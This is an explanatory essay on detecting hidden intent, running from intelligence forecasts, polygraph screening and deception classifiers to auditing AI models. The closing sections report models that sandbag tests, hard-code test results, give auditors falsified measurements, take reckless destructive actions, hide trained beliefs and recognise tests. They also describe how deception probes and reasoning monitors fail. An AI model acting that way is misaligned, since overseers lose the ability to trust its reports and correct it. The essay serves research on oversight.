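The result depends on which questions the analysts had to answer. Many concerned matters such as whether an alliance would last, and the study doesn't separate cases in which someone was trying to deceive the analysts. Rare disasters also hardly affect an average Brier score. If war had followed a single forecast that gave it a 10% chance, the score would have risen from 0.074 to about 0.0745.

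Mandel and Barnes showed that making the forecasts more extreme would have corrected most of the underconfidence. On the office's own scale, 25% became 10%, and 10% became zero. This reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to under five. One of their examples was a judgment that there was a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. The correction would have changed that to zero. This is an improvement across hundreds of forecasts, but it would remove the only sign that an attack was possible for a government deciding whether to prepare for a surprise attack. Mandel and Barnes warn against applying the correction elsewhere without first studying the forecasts there.

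### Which cases become known

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) tried to count deceptions in war, drawing on more than a hundred operations since 1914. Attackers who used deception seldom failed to achieve surprise, and they achieved it much more often than attackers who did not.

This is good evidence that deception has often worked in war, but it doesn't show how likely a new deception is to succeed. Historians rely on people to describe deceptions afterwards, and planners have more reason to describe their successes. A clumsy deception that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the defender's files. Attackers who planned carefully enough to deceive the enemy may also have planned the rest of the operation better, which could have helped them achieve surprise even without the deception. A count of operations that took place also leaves out those the attacker called off.

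Leaving out attacks that were called off after being detected can make observers look worse than they are. Suppose ten countries prepare a surprise attack. The observer detects six of them, and three of those six give up because they have lost surprise. The historical record then contains seven attacks, of which the observer detected three, so its detection rate appears to be 43% instead of 60%. Its warnings about the three abandoned attacks will look like false alarms. The spring of 1973 may have been such a case, since historians still disagree about whether Egypt seriously meant to attack then.

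Secrecy can distort the record in both directions. Intelligence agencies sometimes hide successes to protect a source, but they can also hide embarrassing mistakes. Counts of failures also leave out spies who were never caught.

### Are failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in a 1978 article in *World Politics* that intelligence failures are inevitable. Warning signs are ambiguous, and analysts can't interpret them without prior beliefs, which will sometimes be wrong. Betts thought that leaders' decisions about whether to act on warnings were more often to blame for disasters than the collection of information was. Reforms that help in one respect also do harm in another. An agency that always assumes the worst will waste money, and its false alarms will lead people to ignore it. If an agency appoints somebody to argue against every consensus, people will soon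 stop listening to that person.

Relying on the conception, Israeli intelligence dismissed signs of a real attack in 1973. The KGB made the opposite error with RYAN ten years later, when it saw signs of an attack that the West was not planning. A reform aimed at one of these errors could make the other more likely. Israel had good reason after 1973 to distrust reassuring theories about its enemies, but an agency that distrusts them too much can repeat the KGB's mistake.

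The Canadian record and the American success in 2022 are evidence that the failure rate can be low for some kinds of question, or when the observer has good access to the target's plans. Neither refutes Betts, who did not claim that intelligence usually fails. His argument is strongest for rare surprise attacks, where each side has few past cases to learn from and the attacker can study the defender's assumptions.

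He concluded that governments need "tolerance for disaster", but they can still prepare for it. For example, a country can keep enough troops on its border to survive the first day of an attack that its analysts have called unlikely. In 1973 Israel had only a few hundred soldiers on its forward line along the Suez Canal, partly because it expected to have time to call up its reserves.

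## How well do machines detect concealed intentions in people?

Unlike an invading army, which has to move fuel and troops, a person planning a crime may have almost nothing to move. An observer can then use only what the person says and signs such as changes in voice, expression or pulse.

People read these signs badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, in real time and without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies but also judged 39% of truths to be lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If an observer thought there was a 10% chance that someone was lying, this verdict would raise it to 12%.

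Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) found across 108 studies that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while someone answers questions, and an examiner decides from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. In a typical study, some volunteers commit a mock crime and then deny it. They are lying about something they have just done, and little happens to them if they are caught.

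The median accuracy index for the polygraph in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86. If one liar and one truth-teller take the test, the liar has the more suspicious chart about 86% of the time. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph does much better than chance when the question concerns a specific incident and the person has no training in beating the test.

It also thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate outside the laboratory. Honest people can be afraid too, particularly if they think the examiner already believes they are guilty. Researchers studying real investigations have trouble establishing who was lying, and the test itself can affect what they conclude. A suspect who fails and then confesses counts as a success for the polygraph, while a liar who passes may never be discovered.

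Governments also use the polygraph to screen employees when no crime is known to have happened. The examiner then has to ask something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Screening job applicants also requires predicting what someone will do from what they have done. An applicant who lies about past drug use may never become a spy, and one who does become a spy later may have nothing to hide at the time of the test. The Council found only one field study that directly tested accuracy in screening applicants, and it was flawed.

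### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show why screening is difficult, the National Research Council imagines a workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected from a real one. The examiners can fail everyone whose chart is even mildly suspicious, or only those whose charts are strongly suspicious.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
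| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the lenient threshold, the test catches most of the spies, but about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy it catches. Few loyal employees fail with the strict threshold, but most of the spies pass. The strict test classifies 99.5% of the workforce correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that would be classified correctly if everyone passed.

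Failing has a likelihood ratio of about 5 with the lenient threshold and 51 with the strict one. How much suspicion a failed test justifies therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of spies among the people taking it:

| Base rate | Share of spies among those who fail, lenient | Share of spies among those who fail, strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
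| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% |

The test is the same in every row. Its result would be quite useful to a detective who had already narrowed the search to two suspects, but the same result would be weak evidence about an employee picked at random.

Leak investigations fall somewhere in between. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports on a hunt for people who had talked to journalists. If exactly one of the 50 was a leaker and the test worked as well as in the Council's example, the lenient threshold would catch the leaker four times in five, but about eight innocent people would also fail. Someone who failed would have a 9% chance of being the leaker. If the leaker was not among the 50, every failure would be a false alarm. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, Brian O'Neill (2026),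 who spent 27 years at the CIA, is wary of how certain such tests can seem.

### Watching passengers at airports

In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began posting officers at airports to look for behaviour that might reveal a dangerous passenger. Officers in the programme, called SPOT, worked from a list of indicators. Software that looked for the same indicators would need the same evidence that they are linked to dangerous intent.

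The evidence behind SPOT, the TSA's behaviour-detection programme, is thin. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by 2013 and had deployed it without first validating its scientific basis. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) cites four reviews, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour at a rate no better than chance or slightly above it.

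The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, disagreed. Defense Daily reported that the department's 2011 study had found SPOT more effective than random selection. GAO replied that flaws in the study's methods limited its usefulness, and that differences in how often officers referred passengers raised doubts about the indicators.

Even if the department was right, beating random selection is a low standard. If one passenger in ten million is a terrorist, and officers flag terrorists ten times as often as other passengers, a flagged passenger still has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being a terrorist. Because terrorists are so rare, researchers also have to measure success by something more common, such as arrests, but an officer who is good at spotting people with drugs in their luggage might be no good at spotting a bomber.

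The TSA later tried to support its revised list of 36 indicators with 178 sources. According to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*, GAO accepted three of these sources as valid evidence. Those three supported eight of the indicators. The other 28 might still work, but nobody had shown that they did.

In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no scientific evidence that future behaviour or intent can be inferred from signs of fear or nervousness. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes this finding and points out that innocent people also get nervous when questioned by someone who can make them miss their flight.

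### Voices and faces

A machine can measure a voice more precisely than a person can, but speech may contain little evidence of lying. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a review of 41 studies that examined nine features of speech, including speed, pauses and errors. Only two were reliably linked to lying. Liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch and took slightly longer to answer. A program would be right about 55% of the time using pitch alone and about 54% using response time alone.

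Programs that analyse video can combine many such cues. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe a competition for programs that use both picture and sound. The organisers supplied training data from four sources:

- defendants and witnesses in real trials
- volunteers describing pictures
- students saying whether they liked someone
- guests bluffing on a television show

The next test measured how well the programs worked when the setting changed. The winning team's program was right 71% of the time. It turned measurements of facial movement into written descriptions that a language model then analysed. The second and third teams' programs were right about 57% of the time, and their very low scores on another measure suggest that they put almost every clip in the same category.

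Of the four sources, only the trials involved speakers who had much to lose. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 88% accuracy on these clips, but the program's accuracy averaged 60% when it was trained on two other datasets and tested on a third.

The 88% is also hard to interpret. The trial collection has only 121 clips, from 56 speakers, and its labels come from how the cases ended. If a jury wrongly convicted an honest defendant, a program that called the defendant a liar would be scored as correct. If clips of the same person appear in both training and testing, a program can also score well by recognising the person.

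Results on new people have been better in job interviews. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) compares a program's scores with applicants' own reports of how they had tried to impress the interviewer, which included inventing things about themselves. The program was trained on 121 interviews. On 30 new ones, its scores had correlations of 0.53 to 0.72 with the applicants' reports, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with −0.26 to 0.15 for human interviewers. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and came from a setting similar to the training interviews. An applicant who hid a lie from the interviewer may also have hidden it from the researchers.

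### Written and spoken words

There is much more evidence on text classifiers. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports published up to 2025. The 3,653 classifiers they covered averaged 74% accuracy when half the statements were lies. That is well above the human average of 54% and close to what researchers achieve by coding statements by hand.

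If the error rate is the same for lies and truths, a verdict of "lie" is about 2.9 times as likely when a person is lying as when they are telling the truth. In the Council's imaginary workforce, a flagged employee would have a 0.3% chance of being a spy.

Much of this work has little to do with security, and 42% of the reports were about fake reviews. A quarter of the reports used the same collection of reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid online workers, so a program could score well by learning how each group writes. Only one report in eight relied entirely on statements whose truth the researchers could verify.

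Accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. In some studies, accuracy fell to chance.

Newer technology has helped little. Programs built on transformers, the design behind modern language models, did 3.5 points better than simple statistical programs when developers trained them for the task. Large language models, which researchers mostly asked for a verdict without training them for the task, did about one point worse than the simple programs. Loconte and colleagues suspect that current research methods limit accuracy to 70% to 75%.

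*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested how well Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models from 2024, could detect lies. The model adopted different personas across 12 studies, producing over 19,000 simulated participants, according to Michigan State University (2025). It did best on people describing their feelings about friends, with 58% accuracy, but it leaned towards believing them. In interrogations about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of the people had cheated and were lying about it.

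With a realistic share of liars, the machine's accuracy on one set of interviews fell to 16%. Human judges had scored over 70% on such interviews. A judge who calls nearly everyone a liar will be right only about as often as people lie, and people lie infrequently in most settings.

Today's models are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash and might do better, for example by noticing contradictions in a long interview. But even a more capable model can't detect a lie from the text alone if an honest writer would have written the same thing. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tests programs on arguments that conflict with the writer's own beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks a claim is false can lie by arguing for it, even if everything in the argument is accurate. Programs that had done well on other datasets did little better than chance on this one. Language models tended to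 treat accuracy as a sign of honesty and called most of the arguments truthful. When asked to reason step by step, they leaned towards calling the arguments deceptive instead.

### Lies about plans

Most of this evidence concerns things that have already happened. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* defines a false intention as a future action that someone claims to intend but does not. Researchers had studied lies about the past for half a century before the first study of false intentions appeared, around 2011. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 46 dealt mainly with past events, three with intentions or promises, and two with concealment or omission.

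Findings on detecting lies about past events may not apply to lies about intentions. Someone who saw a robbery can remember details that a liar has to invent. When travellers describe their plans for next weekend, neither the honest ones nor the liars can draw on memories of the trip, because it hasn't happened yet.

*Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants wrote true or false statements about their weekend plans. A program classified more than 80% of the statements correctly, but its accuracy fell to 63% on a new group of people. Liars mentioned more people and places than truth-tellers, although the usual theories predict more detail in honest accounts.

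In another study, researchers asked 84 passengers on a ferry between England and France to tell the truth or lie about why they were travelling. The honest passengers named more specific times when describing their schedule. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, repeated the experiment with 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry and found no such difference. The liars gave more details about places, again the opposite of what the researchers expected. The replication was small enough to miss a real effect, but a border officer could hardly rely on a cue that was absent when the experiment was repeated.

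The experiment closest to a hidden hostile plan is in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019). Some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer, and others planned to install presentation software. An interviewer stopped both groups before they could do it. The would-be attackers used a cover story, while the others told the truth. Neither human coders nor a computer found any difference in plausibility or detail between the two groups' answers.

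These participants lied because researchers asked them to, and none risked prison. Real stakes might make a liar more nervous, but they also give the liar a reason to prepare. An attacker may not even need to lie. Someone who plans to steal documents at a conference can truthfully say that they are attending, name the hotel and show the ticket. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong unless the officer asked a question that the person answered with a lie.

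### When the liar prepares for the test

Laboratory studies measured the polygraph's accuracy on people without training in countermeasures, which are ways of deliberately influencing the result. The National Research Council found that some countermeasures apparently let liars pass under some laboratory conditions, but it could not tell whether they would also fool an examiner trained to look for them. Major spies have the most reason to prepare, and a foreign intelligence service can help them.

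Text classifiers are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that rewritten statements often fooled a classifier that had judged the originals correctly.

Countermeasures make screening results even worse. If half of the spies who would have failed the Council's lenient test learned how to pass it, the test would catch four spies instead of eight, and 1,598 loyal employees would still fail.

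### Is screening useful anyway?

Defenders of the polygraph can accept most of this and still argue that it deters people from spying. The National Research Council thought this was likely to some extent, based on field reports and indirect evidence. Deterrence depends on whether people believe the test works, so even an inaccurate test could deter them. But nobody has a good count of the would-be spies it has kept from applying, and a trained spy who knows the research may be the least likely to be deterred. False accusations, or the fear of them, can also drive away skilled and loyal employees.

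The claim that screening prompts confessions has better support. An admission can be valuable whatever the charts show, because investigators can check it. But many admissions concern something other than what the question was about, and an agency that counts them as successes will overstate how well the test finds spies. A count of confessions also leaves out everyone who kept quiet. The Council warned that a programme in which only a few people fail the test will miss most of the serious offenders who don't confess.

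Defenders also argue that a weak test can be useful as one of several stages. Doctors often screen patients with an imperfect test and then give those who test positive a better one. Suppose everyone who failed the lenient test faced a background investigation that exposed 80% of spies and wrongly implicated 1% of loyal employees, and that the two checks made independent mistakes. About six spies and 16 loyal employees would remain under suspicion, so more than a quarter of the suspects would be spies, compared with 0.5% after the lenient test alone.

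But most of the improvement comes from the investigation, which would have to cover 1,606 people. A second polygraph would be a poor substitute because an anxious employee who failed the first would probably fail again. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of screening in stages. It also noted that polygraph screening lacks a more accurate follow-up test like those doctors use. It advised treating a failed screening test as, at most, a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

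The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted the review, later narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Screening only people in the most sensitive jobs reduces the number of false alarms, but it raises the share of spies among those who fail only if spies are more common in those jobs.

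Loconte and colleagues argue that the fair comparison for text classifiers is with human judges, who do worse. They cite experiments in which people who could overrule an accurate program made its results worse. This is a good argument for using a program instead of an interviewer's hunch when someone has to judge many statements and mistakes do little harm, but a weaker one for screening a workforce, because an agency can instead skip judging each person and spend the money on limiting what any one employee can steal.

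Agencies also have to decide what to do about employees who pass. Passing under the lenient threshold lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, while passing under the strict one lowers it only to about 1 in 1,250. The Council feared that managers who trusted such a result would relax their other precautions.

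## Is hidden intent easier to find when the target is an AI model?

A company that has built an AI model can rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed and record its internal computations, neither of which an employer can do with an employee.

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which get their values in training. When the model receives a prompt, it uses the weights to calculate more numbers, called activations, and from these it produces its answer piece by piece. The company running the model can record all these numbers. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Together, these records give the company more information about the model than any intelligence service gets about an enemy general.

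Replaying a situation is just as useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, one of which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An auditor can send such a model the same bad essay many times and change only where the user claims to work. If the model criticises the essay for other users but not for Anthropic staff, the stated employer caused the difference. The CIA analysts of 1969 could not rerun the border crisis without the Chinese army. But the auditor has to think of changing the employer, and the study's automated auditor rarely did when it could only chat with the model.

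Outsiders often see less than the developer does. When the UK AI Security Institute tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. Researchers collect activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a formula that separates them. Usually it is just a weighted sum:

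score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. A high score means the new activations resemble those from the dishonest answers. The probe learns whatever best separates the two sets, which may not be dishonesty. If every dishonest answer in the examples also broke an instruction, the probe may learn to detect disobedience instead.

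Other interpretability tools try to describe what the activations represent. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into thousands of "features", each responding to something recognisable, such as talk of government regulation. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. With steering, researchers add a pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, and see how the model's answers change.

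### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high training scores rather than what those scores were meant to measure, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams discovered it. This result is encouraging, but the game tested only one model and included no harmless ones, so it did not measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse a harmless model.

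Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests repeatable by using an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess it, giving 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

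| What the auditor could use besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

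None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, these tools slightly lowered the auditor's success rate. On the hardest models, which were trained on examples and given the stronger training, the auditor succeeded in only 22% of runs, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

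The auditor sometimes missed useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, was already one of Anthropic's smaller models when the study came out, so these success rates probably understate what is possible now.

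*AuditBench* always contained something to find, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which might let a dangerous model pass as a weak one. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and probes, they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

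On many tasks, the probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers. But they also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble deciding which results to trust. With only five models, the score is a very rough measure of the auditors' skill.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the evaluation, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. A military analyst can't retrain an enemy's army to find out how well it fights. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goal might resist this training better than models that researchers have trained to underperform.

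Planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues think that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can make a model harder to catch, because the model doesn't need to reason about what it is doing.

### Do deception probes work on new kinds of deception?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a widely studied deception probe. They gave a model simple factual statements, each once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction the model had received. Since the statements were the same under both instructions, the probe could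 not succeed by checking whether they were true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on very different situations, such as a model that concealed insider trading and one that underperformed on safety tests. It scored above 0.96 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, whose median score was 0.86. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the share caught to 73%. An alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of about 73, far higher than any in the research on human liars.

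The result did not hold up well elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe on a smaller model and tested it on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, where its average score was 0.69. On one collection, in which the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows, the probe scored 0.37, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When the model truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX's software, the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

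A better choice of instructions raised the average only to 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each collection after seeing the results raised it to 0.80. But probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain plenty of information that separates lies from honest answers, but to use it the observer needs labelled examples of the same kind of lie, which an observer looking for an unknown hidden plan doesn't have.

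von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes respond to. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The researchers then compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed answers on some of the other tests.

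They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and placed true and false answers after the same prompt. The earlier probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90. A new probe scored 0.98 after training that included cases where following the instructions meant saying something false. Better training examples can therefore fix a known weakness, but there may well be others. On a different model, one of the older probes passed every test designed to expose such confusions and still scored only 0.17 on the role-play answers.

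In all these experiments a prompt induced the model to say false things. Cooney and colleagues also tested models that had acquired a secret through training. They made 13 of them, including one that believed every user was a woman and denied it when asked. Four detectors that had done reasonably well on prompted lies then gave these results, where a balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained liars | Likelihood ratio of an alarm, if both error rates are equal |
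| --- | --- | --- |
| A second model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| A probe applied after asking "Did you lie?" | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Two older detectors | 0.52 and 0.50 | about 1 |

In a comparison of 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of models trained to lie, because all 13 of those had 27 billion parameters.

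### When the target writes down its reasoning

The model that believed its users were women wrote in its reasoning that it held this belief and had decided to deny it. It also used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. An observer without access to the reasoning could therefore find evidence of the belief in the grammar. The model could have avoided this only by translating as if it believed something else.

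Reading the reasoning was the most accurate method partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm that each model held its secret belief. A model that never mentioned the belief in its reasoning would not have qualified for the test. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that auditors who could prompt a model and read its reasoning, but could not see its activations, did better on models that openly used their planted bias in the reasoning (correlation 0.79).

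A written plan to deceive is therefore strong evidence of a plot. Like the quiet border, innocent reasoning is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often plotting models write down their plans. If nine in ten would, and honest models never write anything similar, a clean record divides the odds of a plot by ten. If only half would, it halves them. Nobody knows the share, because researchers mostly confirm plots by finding them in the reasoning.

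*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) noted that the models of the time struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down their reasoning. This gave observers some protection, but it already seems to be weakening. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors. OpenAI says it is still working to keep written reasoning useful for oversight, though its own tests suggest that monitors relying on this reasoning could fail under adversarial conditions.

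### Which models are really deceiving anyone?

A detector of strategic deception needs to be tested on confirmed cases, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect doesn't meet this definition because it fools birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. One could test whether the dog is trying to mislead its owner by seeing what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit.

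Many models that researchers train to deceive may not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a model can learn to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice without having any goal about what Alice believes.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain. MASK, a widely used collection of honesty tests, includes a prompt that casts the model as a guard at a secure facility under the White House who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. If it was writing fiction, the reply shouldn't be labeled a lie, just as a novelist isn't lying to the reader when a character lies.

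A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found the model very hard to convince otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its answers were mistaken but honest. This makes probe results harder to interpret. Some of the "lies" that probes missed may not have been lies, and some that they detected may have been role-play. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

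One response is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce in an experiment, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues did this from the model's reasoning, and acknowledge that their method is somewhat circular. Researchers can only confirm beliefs they can detect somehow, so the lies that are hardest to detect are left out of the tests.

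Cooney and colleagues also distinguish two uses for a detector. One is to become 95% sure that a model has no secret goal, which would require a very reliable detector and which they consider well out of reach. The other is to help an auditor decide where to look next. A much weaker detector can do this, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. For example, an auditor who gets a tip that a model favours Russia can check the tip by asking the model about many policy disputes, without settling whether the model knows that it is biased. Today's probes seem better suited to this second use.

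Deception that nobody planted would be more convincing ground truth. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 giving auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, and underperforming on tests to keep its capabilities. It did this less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. No one had trained GPT-5 to deceive as part of an experiment, but the testers had designed the scenarios, and the goals in their prompts strongly affected how often it deceived. Testers who supply a goal can't learn much about which goals the model would have had without it.

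Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes something closer to a natural case, because Anthropic had not planted the behaviour. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and its activations indicated that it was aware of doing something wrong at the time. This is evidence that interpretability tools can detect awareness of wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret plan, because the model was pursuing the user's goal.

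### Are there beliefs for a probe to read?

Levinstein and Herrmann question whether probes can detect lies at all, on both empirical and conceptual grounds. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones, and found that they misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. If a probe had identified the model's belief that Paris is in France, it should also rate "Paris is not in France" as false. These probes must have learned some other property of the sentences.

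Better training examples can fix this failure. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, learned from both plain and negated statements. The conceptual problem is harder to fix, because it is unclear what it means for a model to have a belief when its answers change so easily with the prompt.

Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. A belief in this sense may not correspond to any pattern that a probe can find. They compare such a model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although the program may have no representation of a discovered attack and may find each one separately by searching through moves. On a rival view, a belief has to be a representation inside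 the system, so a model without that representation doesn't have the belief.

von Klinski and colleagues partly avoid the dispute by defining a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times and kept only those the assistant answered correctly. Their probe could then recover this default answer while the model was playing a character who disagreed. This works for questions like whether the Earth goes round the Sun. It is much harder to apply to a question like "Do you intend to sabotage this project?", since a model with such a plan always has an incentive to lie about it, and the researchers have no independent way to check the answer.

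### Models that recognise a test

Results from replays and auditing games apply to real use only if the model would behave the same way there. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", Transformer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested, while Anthropic's card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 says that this model mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models.

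How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens their results depends on which tests it recognises. Imagine a hostile model that misbehaves in one in ten of the situations it thinks are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it takes 100 tests and recognises a random 41 of them, its chance of a clean record is still only 0.2%. If it recognises every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, it is certain to get a clean record, so that record is not evidence of good intent.

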